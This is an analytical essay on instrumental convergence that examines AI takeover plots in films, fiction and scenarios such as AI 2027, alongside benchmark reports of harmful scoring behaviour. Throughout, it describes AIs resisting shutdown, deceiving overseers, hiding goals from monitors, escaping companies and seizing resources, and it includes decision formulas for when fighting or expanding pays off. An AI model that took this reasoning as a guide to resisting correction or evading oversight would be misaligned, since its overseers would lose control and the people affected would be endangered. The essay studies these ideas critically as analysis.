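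The demonstration depends on the rules, though. In the early Civilization games, covering the map with as many cities as possible worked so well that players named the strategy "infinite city sprawl". The designers of later games added penalties to discourage it. In Civilization V (2010), each new city made the population less happy and new social policies harder to get. Many experienced players, as clever and as keen to win as before, settled on about four cities because the new rules made further expansion less worthwhile.

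Endgame: Singularity went through a similar change. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, players could once run on an unlimited number of stolen computers until people began to react on day 22. Now, at all but the easiest level, an AI can have only ten bases before people interfere. If players of the old version learned that a new AI should spread as fast as it can, that lesson came from that version's rules.

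This is like the two doors, but here a designer decides how hard it is to go through the larger one. Most strategy games make it easy, because expanding is fun and gives the player something to do. Their designers also choose to keep score. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a game for some 50 players whose designer considered having no win conditions and simply letting the simulation run. That version felt more "scientific", but the designer decided that the game needed a way to win to be satisfying to play.

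So in a game, the goal-replacement test needs one more step. After changing the AI's goal, we should change how difficult expansion is and see whether the AI still expands. If it would then stop at four cities, its original expansion depended on how easy the game made it. Real-world conditions encourage some kinds of expansion and discourage others. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a power station is expensive and has owners who would notice if an AI took it.

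### AI systems that play for points

The same difficulty affects research in which the player is an actual AI. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The researchers used a language model to label more than half a million scenes in the games for behavior such as deception, harm to others and gains in power. They could then compare an agent's score with the actions that earned it.

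In the benchmark, agents trained to collect points tended to make ruthless choices. Instructing language models to behave morally made them less harmful but usually lowered their scores. However, people wrote the stories and decided which achievements earned points, and adventure writers like intrigue. An agent that schemes its way to a throne may have learned that these writers reward scheming. The benchmark was useful early evidence that training for a score can produce harmful behaviour nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that intelligent agents seek power in general. The language models it tested are also far less capable than those of 2026.

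Later tests are closer to ordinary work. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs released in 2025, a model runs a vending machine business for many simulated months, buying stock, setting prices and writing to suppliers. In early 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had agreed on prices with competitors and had promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it. Both actions would help a business selling almost anything, so they pass the goal-replacement test. But the designers had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so here too they chose the score.

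## Do film AIs turn on people for instrumental reasons?

The goal-replacement test is easy to apply to film AIs because they, or other characters, tend to explain why they act as they do. People often misremember these explanations. In most of the films below, the machine says little or nothing about hating anyone, and the conflict tends to start when somebody tries to switch it off or take away something it needs.

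### HAL 9000 gives two reasons

In Stanley Kubrick's 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL predicts that an antenna part will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it, and a twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. In the Humanities Institute's account, HAL first cuts off Poole's oxygen during a spacewalk, then kills the three sleepers while Bowman is outside trying to rescue him, and finally refuses to let Bowman back in.

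In an exchange transcribed on a University of Illinois course page, HAL explains why it won't open the door. It says the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and that it knows the two men were planning to disconnect it, which it also can't allow. This is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence. HAL believes the mission can't succeed without it, so it has to stay on. It would have the same reason to keep the door shut if its goal were to map Jupiter's moons, or even just to take one photograph on arrival, because a disconnected computer can't do either.

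Killing the sleepers is harder to justify. They are the survey team, so a computer devoted to the mission has a reason to keep them alive. They would endanger HAL only if somebody woke them and told them what had happened. With Bowman locked outside, HAL could have left them asleep.

The finished film never explains why HAL was wrong about the antenna. Arthur C. Clarke wrote the novel alongside the screenplay, and SF Encyclopedia's *2001* entry credits the novel with clearly explaining what baffled film audiences. In the novel, HAL's makers designed it to report the truth, but its orders are to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. The strain causes errors, which lead to the threat of disconnection. HAL has never slept, so it takes disconnection for death. It decides, without rancor or pity, to remove the two men and finish the mission alone.

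In Kubrick and Clarke's draft script from December 1965, in The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey* (1965), a scientist on Earth gives much the same account. Some of HAL's conduct makes more sense in the draft than in the film. The antenna fails partway through a message from Mission Control about transferring HAL's work to a computer on Earth. HAL then asks whether Bowman has regained full confidence in it, and says it wouldn't want anyone to disconnect it, "even temporarily". It kills the sleepers only after Bowman has begun to wake them, so their deaths have an obvious use. HAL also cites a rule that the computer takes command when the crew are dead or incapacitated, which gives a computer that wants command a reason to harm them.

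These explanations make HAL a slightly worse example of instrumental convergence. The scientist in the draft, who admits to speculating, thinks HAL was protecting itself from what must have looked like "human tormentors". Acting from fear of death or a grievance against one's makers is different from protecting oneself in order to complete a mission. In the novel, HAL has both kinds of motive, since it is afraid and also means to carry on with the voyage. The order to lie explains how the crew came to threaten HAL, and a computer with nothing to hide might never have made the mistake. But once the crew threatened HAL, nearly any mission would have given it a reason to resist.

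### Colossus prevents war

In Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970), Charles Forbin designs Colossus, a computer that runs America's nuclear defenses, and gives it permanent control of the missiles. Colossus soon detects Guardian, a similar Soviet system, and asks for a connection. The two governments allow it, then cut the line for fear of exposing their secrets. According to the synopsis in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, the computers prepare to attack each other's countries until the governments restore the link, but one American missile still destroys a Russian town. When Forbin and Guardian's designer plot against the machines, the machines order the designer's execution.

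Colossus states its final goal in a speech to the world, which RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war." It says it has succeeded. It admits to killing thousands of people to establish control, and says this will prevent millions of deaths later. A writer in Strange Horizons takes the speech at face value: people start wars, so a computer that has to prevent war must control people. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* instead describes the computer as developing "ambitions of its own".

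If Forbin had built Colossus to prove theorems, it would still seek the link with Guardian, because Guardian is the only other computer of its class. It would still guard against sabotage and plan to extend itself into more machines, as it announces in the same speech. But it would have much less reason to govern humanity permanently. Preventing war is an unusual goal because it consists almost entirely of controlling people.

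The film supports two readings of Colossus's promise to end famine and disease. Preventing war doesn't obviously require either, so the promise may reflect a separate ambition. But Colossus also predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest, and curing their diseases could help it win them over. The AI in Universal Paperclips similarly cures diseases to gain trust.

### Skynet has two origin stories

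In the script of The Terminator (1984) on the website Movie script stuff, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes Skynet as a new defense computer "trusted to run it all". It became intelligent, "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In this account, nobody tries to switch it off.

Terminator 2 (1991) retells the story. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and becomes self-aware on August 29. When its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. The journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes the speeches from both films in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* and points out that Skynet concludes people are a threat in the first film, while in the second they actually threaten it.

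A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that an AI cares only about being able to pursue its goal, and that being able to do so is worth V to it, where V is more than zero. If it fights, it survives with probability p. If it does not fight, it stays in operation with probability q. Fighting is the better choice when

pV > qV, which means p > q

V drops out, so the answer is the same whatever the goal is. In the 1991 story q is close to zero, so a 10% chance of surviving a nuclear war is better than almost no chance. In the 1984 story nobody has acted against Skynet. If good behavior would have given it a 70% chance of staying in operation, then starting a war with a 10% chance of survival was a very bad decision. Both percentages are only illustrations. For an AI that cares about the people it would kill, their deaths count against fighting, and V no longer drops out.

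Even the Skynet of *Terminator 2* (1991) overlooks the option of threatening people before attacking them. A nuclear war destroys power stations, factories and the technicians who keep a computer running, and Skynet could hardly have replacements for them 25 days after going online. Colossus also has nuclear weapons, but it uses them on one town and gets what it asked for. An AI with almost any goal would do better to try a threat first, unless people were already about to shut it down.

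Reese's word "threat" in the first film is also ambiguous. He may mean a threat to Skynet, which would make the extermination self-protection. Or Skynet, a defense computer whose job is to deal with threats, may have classed everyone as a threat. Slow Boring leans towards this second reading, in which Skynet has some kind of instruction to eliminate threats. In that case the killing is Skynet's final goal, and a computer with a different goal, such as proving theorems, would not share that reason to kill.

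Later in the script, Reese says that Skynet "had no choice" about sending the Terminator back in time, because the human resistance had already smashed its defenses. This step easily passes the test, since an agent with any goal will take a long shot such as time travel when q is zero.

### Ava has to get out of the room

In *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer named Caleb wins a week at the remote home of Nathan, his company's founder. Nathan wants him to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy and then his help. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film, she has to dupe the infatuated Caleb to escape, and by the end Nathan is dead and Caleb is locked inside the compound.

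Ava never states a final goal. She tells Caleb that she would like to stand at a busy city intersection and watch people, and in the last scene she goes to one. If that is what she wants, her goal is very modest, but she still has to escape to achieve it. She also has to do it soon, because Nathan intends to wipe her memory and build the next model. In Universal Paperclips, an AI with a small goal had no use for the takeover, but Ava's small goal gives her nearly as strong a reason to escape as a large one would, because if she stays she will lose everything that makes her Ava. Her deception of Caleb is instrumental too, since he is her only way of getting the doors open.

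In *Ex Machina*, Nathan tells Caleb that he set up the whole week as a maze with one exit, to see whether Ava would use Caleb to get through it. If he also built her to want to escape, then escape is her final goal rather than an instrumental one. The film doesn't make clear whether he did.

Leaving Caleb behind is a colder decision. He knows what she is and could tell others, so a robot with some other goal might also lock him in. But it might equally take him along, since he is devoted to helping and can drive. Ava shows no anger at Caleb as she leaves and hardly pays him any attention, which fits an agent that has no further use for him.

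### The Entity and its bunker

The Entity, the enemy in Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning (2023) and The Final Reckoning (2025), began as an American cyberweapon meant to sabotage a Russian submarine. It tricks the submarine's crew into firing a torpedo that comes back and sinks them. It then spreads through banks, intelligence agencies and military networks. Its original source code is still in the wreck, behind a lock with a two-part key. Governments want the key to control the Entity, but the hero, Ethan Hunt, wants to destroy the Entity.

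Much of the first film's plot is therefore about an AI trying to keep people away from its code. This covers two items on Bostrom's list, self-preservation and goal-content integrity, because destroying the Entity would end it and controlling it would mean giving it somebody else's goals. An AI that wanted to make staples or prove theorems would send agents after the key for the same reasons, so the chase passes the test.

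The second film is less convincing. The Entity takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, apparently to use them, and it needs access to a secure data vault in South Africa to survive the war. But it needs the vault only because it plans to start that war. An AI that already controlled the world's networks would gain more by keeping the electricity on. Neither film gives the Entity a clear final goal that would make the war worthwhile, so the plan seems to be there because the plot needed an ending.

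### What hatred looks like

In The Matrix (1999), by contrast, Agent Smith's hostility to people is not purely instrumental. Smith, a program that polices a simulated world, has captured the rebel leader Morpheus and wants the access codes to the last human city. He expects to be free to leave the simulation once the city falls, and any program that wanted to leave would want the codes. But during the interrogation he also compares humanity to a virus and a plague, and complains about the smell. This disgust does not help him get the codes, and a program could want them without feeling it.

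The other machines in The Matrix have an instrumental reason for keeping people alive, since they use human bodies as a source of energy. It is a poor one. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off

2,000 × 4,184 J ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 97 watts

and all of it comes from the food, which the machines could have burned directly. They are right to want energy, but almost any other way of getting it would be better.

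In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the computer AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years in order to torture them. The torture takes effort and serves only AM's hatred, so AM would stop if it wanted to prove theorems instead.

| AI | Final goal | When it turns | Instrumental goal | With another goal in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
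| HAL 9000 | Complete the mission | It learns that the crew may disconnect it | Staying on | Still resists; killing the sleepers is doubtful |
| Colossus | Prevent war | Governments cut its link to Guardian | Computing power and control | Still wants the link; has little reason to rule |
| Skynet (1984) | Unstated, perhaps to eliminate threats | It judges all people a threat | Perhaps self-protection | Depends on what "threat" means |
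| Skynet (1991) | Unstated | Its operators try to pull the plug | Staying on | Still resists; nuclear war is doubtful |
| Ava | Unstated, perhaps to see the world | Hidden until the escape | Getting out before Nathan wipes her memory | Still escapes and deceives |
| The Entity | Unstated | It sinks the submarine | Guarding its own code | Still guards the code; has no reason for the war |
| Agent Smith | To leave the simulation | Hostile from the start | Getting the codes | Still wants the codes; the contempt disappears |

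### Is AI risk like The Terminator?

People who work on AI risk have long complained about comparisons with The Terminator. On the podcast The Weeds in March 2021, Yglesias played the journalist Kelsey Piper a clip from Terminator 2 and asked whether that was for real. She answered that science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious AI a cartoon fear that nobody was really talking about. Yudkowsky agreed and said that no serious person expects computers to acquire, for no reason, a "terminal desire" (a final goal, in this report's terms) to do nasty things to people.

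In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous forum writer skluug (2022) collects these remarks and argues that the hatred isn't in the films. Skynet kills people because it sees them as a threat, or because they try to switch it off, so the plot is "one of instrumental convergence". skluug suggests that people who remember a hateful Skynet may be thinking of The Matrix. The essay also argues that the basic worry has only two parts, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals, and that The Terminator contains both.

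The scripts support skluug on the question of hatred, since neither Reese's speech nor the one in Terminator 2 mentions it. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* presents the Terminator as an obstacle to sensible discussion, but even it describes the franchise's robot as driven "only by ruthless logic", which is hard to reconcile with hatred. Critics may be partly misremembering the films. According to skluug, a Vox article rejecting the comparison said that people had built Skynet to slaughter people. The article's writer replied under the essay and admitted to not having seen the film in a while.

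But skluug also claims more than the films contain. They show an AI that fights people in order to survive, but no character says what Skynet wants to survive for. Yglesias supplies that step himself in Slow Boring when he explains that Skynet "can't achieve its goals if it's dead". A viewer could just as reasonably conclude that a computer acquires an urge to live when it becomes self-aware, since in Terminator 2 the urge follows self-awareness within a few lines. Arbital's plane ticket example was meant to prevent this misreading. The attempt to pull the plug in the 1991 film meets Yudkowsky's demand for cause and effect fairly well, but the 1984 film, where Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, hardly meets it at all.

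The critics have a stronger case about how the films look. According to Filmsite's *Terminator 2*, the film opens with a metal foot crushing a human skull, and the camera then moves up to a skeleton with glowing red eyes. The reasons for the war take up less than a minute of dialogue. A viewer who remembers the images but not the dialogue will remember something very like malice. As skluug concedes, the films also make the war a roughly fair fight, with machines that never do anything especially clever. skluug's essay answers, consistently, that the real danger would then be "worse than Terminator".

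HAL would be a better example for both sides because it states its goal and the threat to that goal in two consecutive replies, and it stays polite throughout.

### Power that somebody hands over

Most of these machines never have to acquire power. HAL runs the ship from the beginning of the voyage, and Forbin gives Colossus the missiles in the opening scene. In Terminator 2, the government buys Skynet and removes human decisions from strategic defense. None of the three gathers money, computing power or allies beforehand. Colossus talks about extending itself into more machines, but only after it has won.

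People might really hand over power like this. Slow Boring argues that competing armed forces will keep building such systems because each fears falling behind. An AI that is given power doesn't need to gather it, so the handover removes the stage at which the AI would have to choose between getting resources by trade, persuasion or theft. The researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems seek influence because it helps with so many goals. The Vox article took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that he meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example.

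A film has about two hours, and audiences expect a moment when the machine turns on people. A capable AI would have good reason to avoid such a moment while it still needed them. Of the AIs in the table, Ava comes closest to behaving this way, because she is pleasant to Caleb until the doors are open. The Entity collects money, secrets and human followers, but much of its growth happens between the two films, and the characters report it afterward.

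Transcendence (2014) is a rare film that shows an AI gathering resources. The AI, made from a dying scientist's mind, earns a fortune on the financial markets, builds a data center under a desert town, and heals sick people, whom it can then control. The government and the scientist's former friends conclude that it is preparing to take over the world, and they attack. The ending suggests that it was trying to repair the environment, as the scientist's wife had always wanted, but its money, computers and grateful patients would have looked the same if it had been planning a takeover.

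## What do written stories explain that films leave out?

Terminator 2 covers Skynet's reasons for starting a war in a few lines, and viewers have to fill in the rest. A prose writer has room to follow an AI from its final goal through each intermediate step, including the plans it considers and rejects. Readers can then check which steps follow from the AI's goal and situation, and which depend on something the author arranged, such as a lucky discovery or a door that somebody forgot to lock.

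### Machines that protect people

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which Galaxy Press dates to July 1947, sleek robots called humanoids arrive in a small town. Their final goal is to follow their directive, which Galaxy Press quotes as "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". According to Writing Atlas' plot summary, a humanoid soon visits Underhill, who sells older, clumsier robots in the town, and presses him to liquidate his business. The humanoids go on to take over everyone's work and remove whatever could hurt anyone. Kirkus Reviews' review of *The Humanoids*, the novel that grew out of the story, describes a world in which they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new.

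Nearly everything people do involves some risk, so a machine that has to prevent harm, and gives no weight to freedom, has a reason to control nearly everything. Williamson reasons through this central step carefully, but he simply gives the humanoids the power to take control, since they never break down and no government can stop them. He also decides that guarding people comes before obeying them, and that nobody can change the directive, not even Sledge, the scientist who invented the humanoids.

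Like Colossus, the humanoids have a final goal that consists largely of controlling people. If they wanted to prove theorems instead, they would have no reason to take away kitchen knives. But they would still have a reason to stop Sledge when he tries to destroy the distant computer that runs them all, because they can do nothing without it.

### The Machines preserve themselves

In an appreciation of Williamson's story, William H. Stoddard treats it as a reply to earlier stories about benevolent robots, several of which Isaac Asimov had written. Benevolent machines also take control in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), but one character calls the result horrible and another suggests that it may be wonderful.

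Computers called the Machines run the world economy, and small problems have appeared, such as overproduction at World Steel and a two-month delay to a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot expert Susan Calvin thinks the Machines are causing the problems themselves. She reasons that they must not let humanity come to harm, that economic disruption harms humanity most, and that the likeliest cause of disruption would be the destruction of the Machines. "Their first care, therefore," she says, "is to preserve themselves, for us." So they are quietly arranging for their opponents to lose their posts.

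This is the argument for self-preservation as an instrumental goal, more than half a century before Omohundro's paper. It matters because Asimov's laws of robotics, which Roger Clarke quotes on his website, are ranked. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. A robot's built-in instruction to survive therefore ranks below human orders. Calvin instead derives the Machines' need to survive from the First Law, which ranks above orders, so they could refuse an order to shut down that a robot protecting itself only under the Third Law would have to obey.

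Asimov gives the Machines enough foresight to predict how far each executive will disobey, and to adjust their instructions so that the disobedience produces the right result. Calvin's account is a guess, as she admits, because the Machine that Byerley questioned said only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

A machine built to produce as much steel as possible would have the same reason to get rid of hostile directors, but no reason to be gentle. Asimov's Machines are allowed to do only the least harm necessary, so their opponents lose a factory or a job but can still earn a living. The story shows how a final goal can limit the means used to pursue it, which the films rarely do.

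### Clippy weighs its options

The AI in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) wants only reward, the score it gets in training for succeeding at tasks. One night during training, it forms a concept of itself and realizes that the reward comes from software on computers much like its own. If it controlled those computers, it could set the reward as high as it liked. But people could still switch them off, so it would also have to protect them permanently. This second step is the more important one, because it gives even an AI that could grant itself unlimited reward a reason to take over the world.

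Branwen adds a stranger step, in which the AI reads an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that turns on its makers to produce paperclips, and notices that its own history fits the story. It gives itself a 0.001% chance of being Clippy, starts to act a little like Clippy, and takes this as further evidence. The idea is ingenious, but the argument doesn't need it, because an agent that cared only about reward could make the same plan whatever it believed about its identity.

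After escaping to a rented server, Clippy, as the narrator now calls it, has to decide whether to lie low for years or expand at once. Suppose that expanding at once succeeds with probability f. Lying low succeeds with probability s if nobody has noticed the escape and always fails if somebody has, and n is the chance that somebody has noticed. Expanding at once is the better choice when

f > (1 − n)s

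If f is 60% and s is 90%, for example, n has to be more than a third. Clippy feels sure that nobody has noticed, so it should probably wait. It expands at once because it can't be completely certain and "the rewards are enormous". But both plans lead to the same rewards, so their size doesn't affect which plan is better, just as the value of Skynet's goal didn't. Clippy's choice makes sense only if it cares much more about reward now than reward later. Branwen calls the choice a mistake that any rational entity would make, which seems too generous to Clippy. A film, though, would hardly have shown the decision at all.

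Clippy next acquires money, computing power and copies of itself, in that order. It exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency, rents computers with the proceeds, and then finds a flaw in the Linux operating system that gives it about a billion machines. An AI with almost any large goal could use all of these. But Branwen's story also assumes a lot of luck. The AI's sudden jump in ability has six possible causes, most of them introduced with "perhaps", and Branwen doesn't choose among them. The alarms at the AI's company also fail, and a useful software flaw turns up whenever the plot needs one.

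### Sable and the careful company

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains Sable, an advanced reasoning model, and sets it to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable has strange preferences that nobody at Galvanic intended, which Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately leave vague. It works out that it can satisfy these preferences better if Galvanic does not control it. It hides this conclusion, gets a copy of itself out of the company, gathers money and computers, and eventually causes a pandemic that makes people depend on AI for treatment.

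The argument depends mainly on the first inference, which works for almost any preferences that Galvanic would want to train away. The book's online supplement also gives reasons for some later steps. Other things being equal, an AI would prefer a fast plan, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. It would also want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, and since how fast they worked would set its deadline, it might have to act before it was ready.

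The *If Anyone Builds It* website is unusually open about the choices behind the Sable story. It says the set-up was chosen because it is "plausible and easy to write". One page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, describes the scenario as especially slow and comprehensible, and points out that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Another, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, explains that the company was made cautious so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. Galvanic's caution strengthens the story, because an AI that can beat a careful company can presumably beat a careless one.

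But the authors also choose Galvanic's moves. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* describes the company's decision to continue despite warning signs as, in a sense, the point of no return. Nothing in Sable's reasoning forces that decision. The authors also choose Sable's abilities. In a note comparing its retelling with the book, the video channel AI in Context explains that it changed some of these abilities because the book's Sable can do things that the best models of the time could not, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words.

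### The AI that stays

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain trains a series of agents to do AI research, none of which ever tries to escape. At first they gather information and resources to be better assistants. Reasoning this through every time uses computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. Instrumental goals turn into final ones, much as a person might start saving for a house and end up a miser. By September 2027, Agent-4 has a jumble of goals, including doing research, gaining influence and staying in operation. It protects itself as a collective, although its individual copies don't mind being switched off.

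Agent-4 secretly holds back research that might expose it. Its monitors notice, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 earns the trust of the company and the government, directs the building of robot factories, and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030, the AI that both sides adopt under the deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

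The AI's choice to stay inside its company is central to the scenario's argument. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the choice in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies own most of the computers on which an advanced AI could run, so an escaped AI would fall behind those still inside, and people might catch it. An AI that stays can go from advising its company to running it, and then do the same with the government. This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI's goals, and it makes the escapes of Clippy and Sable seem hasty.

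AI 2027's largest assumption is that Agent-4 succeeds in giving Agent-5 the goal it chose, after people had failed to do the same with Agent-4. When the interviewer raised this, Lifland replied that Agent-4 probably put at least a thousand times as much effort into the problem, adjusted for quality. That is a good reason to expect Agent-4 to do better than people, but not necessarily to succeed. The story's killing of humanity is also doubtful. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, because keeping people alive would use so few of its resources.

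The authors have since moved their dates both later and earlier. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level across the board, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their forecast for an AI that could replace the best programmers back by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that the lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved a similar forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

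These revisions are about when such an AI might arrive, not what it would do. Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) tests the argument more directly by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. According to Lifland, an AI in the story does leave, by making it look as if China has stolen it.

### Ten likely steps

A detailed story tends to feel more likely than it is. Suppose that a story has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

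0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only lower its probability. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would break off relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of a break in relations, with no mention of an invasion. The first group gave higher estimates, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Readers' reactions, such as those surveyed at a Harvard event on the Yudkowsky and Soares book, can show that a story is convincing, but not that it is likely.

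Lifland accepts this trade-off. He recalls giving the exact goals in *AI 2027* a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, so the story as written can't be more likely than that. But always choosing the most likely next event would not have solved the problem. If there is a 3% chance each month of some wild event, the most likely story for any month leaves it out, yet the chance of at least one such event in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%.

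In October 2007, Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* warned more broadly against treating fiction as evidence. People kept answering his remarks about advanced AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were cases from history. He argued that no story can be a proper forecast, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. To show what a story written as a forecast would look like, he wrote a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

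He also argued that people who start from a film skip most of the work, which is finding the few possibilities that deserve discussion, and let a scriptwriter choose one for them. He compared asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in The Matrix, to discussing a 100-bit proposition for which nobody has the first 98 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ of them to four. Yudkowsky admitted to a related mistake. He had indignantly defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled" before remembering that the man didn't exist.

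The warning also applies to Sable, though not equally to every step. Readers can agree that Clippy would need to protect its computers without relying on the story as evidence, because the reasoning would be just as good in a textbook. But the software flaw that hands an AI a billion machines is a plot device, so it doesn't show that real software must contain such a flaw.

### Many routes to the same end

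Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their story illustrates one of many routes. The relevant part of the book has the title "One Extinction Scenario", as SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records, and the online supplement argues that the outcome is bad for people whatever the details. If there were ten independent routes like the one above, the chance that at least one would succeed is

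1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

So a story can be unlikely while its ending is likely. But this calculation assumes that the routes have nothing in common. Suppose instead that all ten share their first three steps and differ only in the other seven. The chance of the ending is then

0.8³ × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁷)¹⁰) ≈ 46%

and since 0.8³ is about 51%, no number of extra routes could raise it above that. The routes may also fail together later on. Better security, for instance, could block the theft of cryptocurrency and the takeover of other people's computers at the same time.

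The reply therefore works only for steps that have substitutes. If Sable could not cause a pandemic, it might find another way to make people depend on it, and if Clippy's cryptocurrency had been sound, it could have earned or stolen money elsewhere. But in both stories, and in *AI 2027*, every route to takeover requires that the AI has goals that conflict with people's, that people fail to correct those goals in time, and that the AI is capable enough to win. Thinking of another weapon will not persuade critics who doubt one of these steps. Lifland calls the takeover in *AI 2027* "overdetermined", but only once everyone is deferring to misaligned AIs that run everything, and by then all three steps have happened.

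## Does a dangerous AI need a single goal that it takes literally?

Every takeover story needs an AI whose goals conflict with people's. In the most common version, somebody gives a machine an order and it carries the order out literally. This plot is much older than computers, and it relies on assumptions that the argument for instrumental convergence does not need.

### From Midas to the paperclip order

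In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers King Midas a wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Soon he can't eat or drink. (In the 1850s, Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns to gold.) Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, treat Midas as an early warning about AI agents. Bacchus gave him exactly what he asked for, but Midas couldn't list in advance all the exceptions his wish needed. Raghavan and Schneier think nobody who gives a task to an AI agent can do that either.

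In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water for a bath and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves go on carrying water until his master comes home.

Neither the golden touch nor the broom plans anything. Midas washes his gift away in a river, and the gift does nothing to stop him. The broom keeps working after the apprentice chops it with an axe, but it never tried to hide the axe. An agent that foresaw his next move would have hidden it, whatever it had been told to fetch. The old tales are about how hard it is to say what one wants, not about self-preservation.

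The psychologist Gary Marcus applied the comparison to AI in a 2012 New Yorker article. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the article to attack it. Marcus wrote that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip, and that almost any easy fix leads back to "a genie that's given us what we've asked for". People often tell the paperclip story in the same way. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun introduces it as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, in which someone gives a machine the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

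Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* comes closer to illustrating instrumental convergence. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the future its owner described occurs. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and it treats any future in which someone presses the button as very bad. When the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him. This happens without any understanding or malice, because the pump only selects futures in which nobody presses the button, and those include some in which the owner is dead.

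### Three reasons for dead fish

Suppose that a town puts an AI in charge of keeping its river clean, and one morning all the fish are dead.

The AI may have misread the instruction and taken "clean" to mean free of everything except water. If it wants to do what the town meant, it will restock the river once somebody explains the mistake, and it won't repeat it.

The AI may instead have known exactly what the town meant and wanted something else. In this case, its engineers rewarded it in training for low readings on the pollution sensors, and low readings became its final goal. Fish raise the readings slightly, so the AI had a reason to get rid of them. It would learn nothing new from an explanation of what the town meant. It would also have a reason to hide its goal, because if the town found out, it would retrain the AI.

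The AI might also have a dozen goals, such as low readings, cheap electricity and a perfect computer model of the currents, and even like fish a little. It needed the water for its turbines, and it cared about that more than about the fish. If the town complained, it might get a concession, but only a small one, because the AI cares only a little about the fish or the town.

The stories treat these cases as the same because the fish die in all of them, but the cases differ in how the AI responds to an explanation. In the first, people can fix the mistake afterwards if the damage isn't too great, while in the other two they may have to overcome the AI's resistance.

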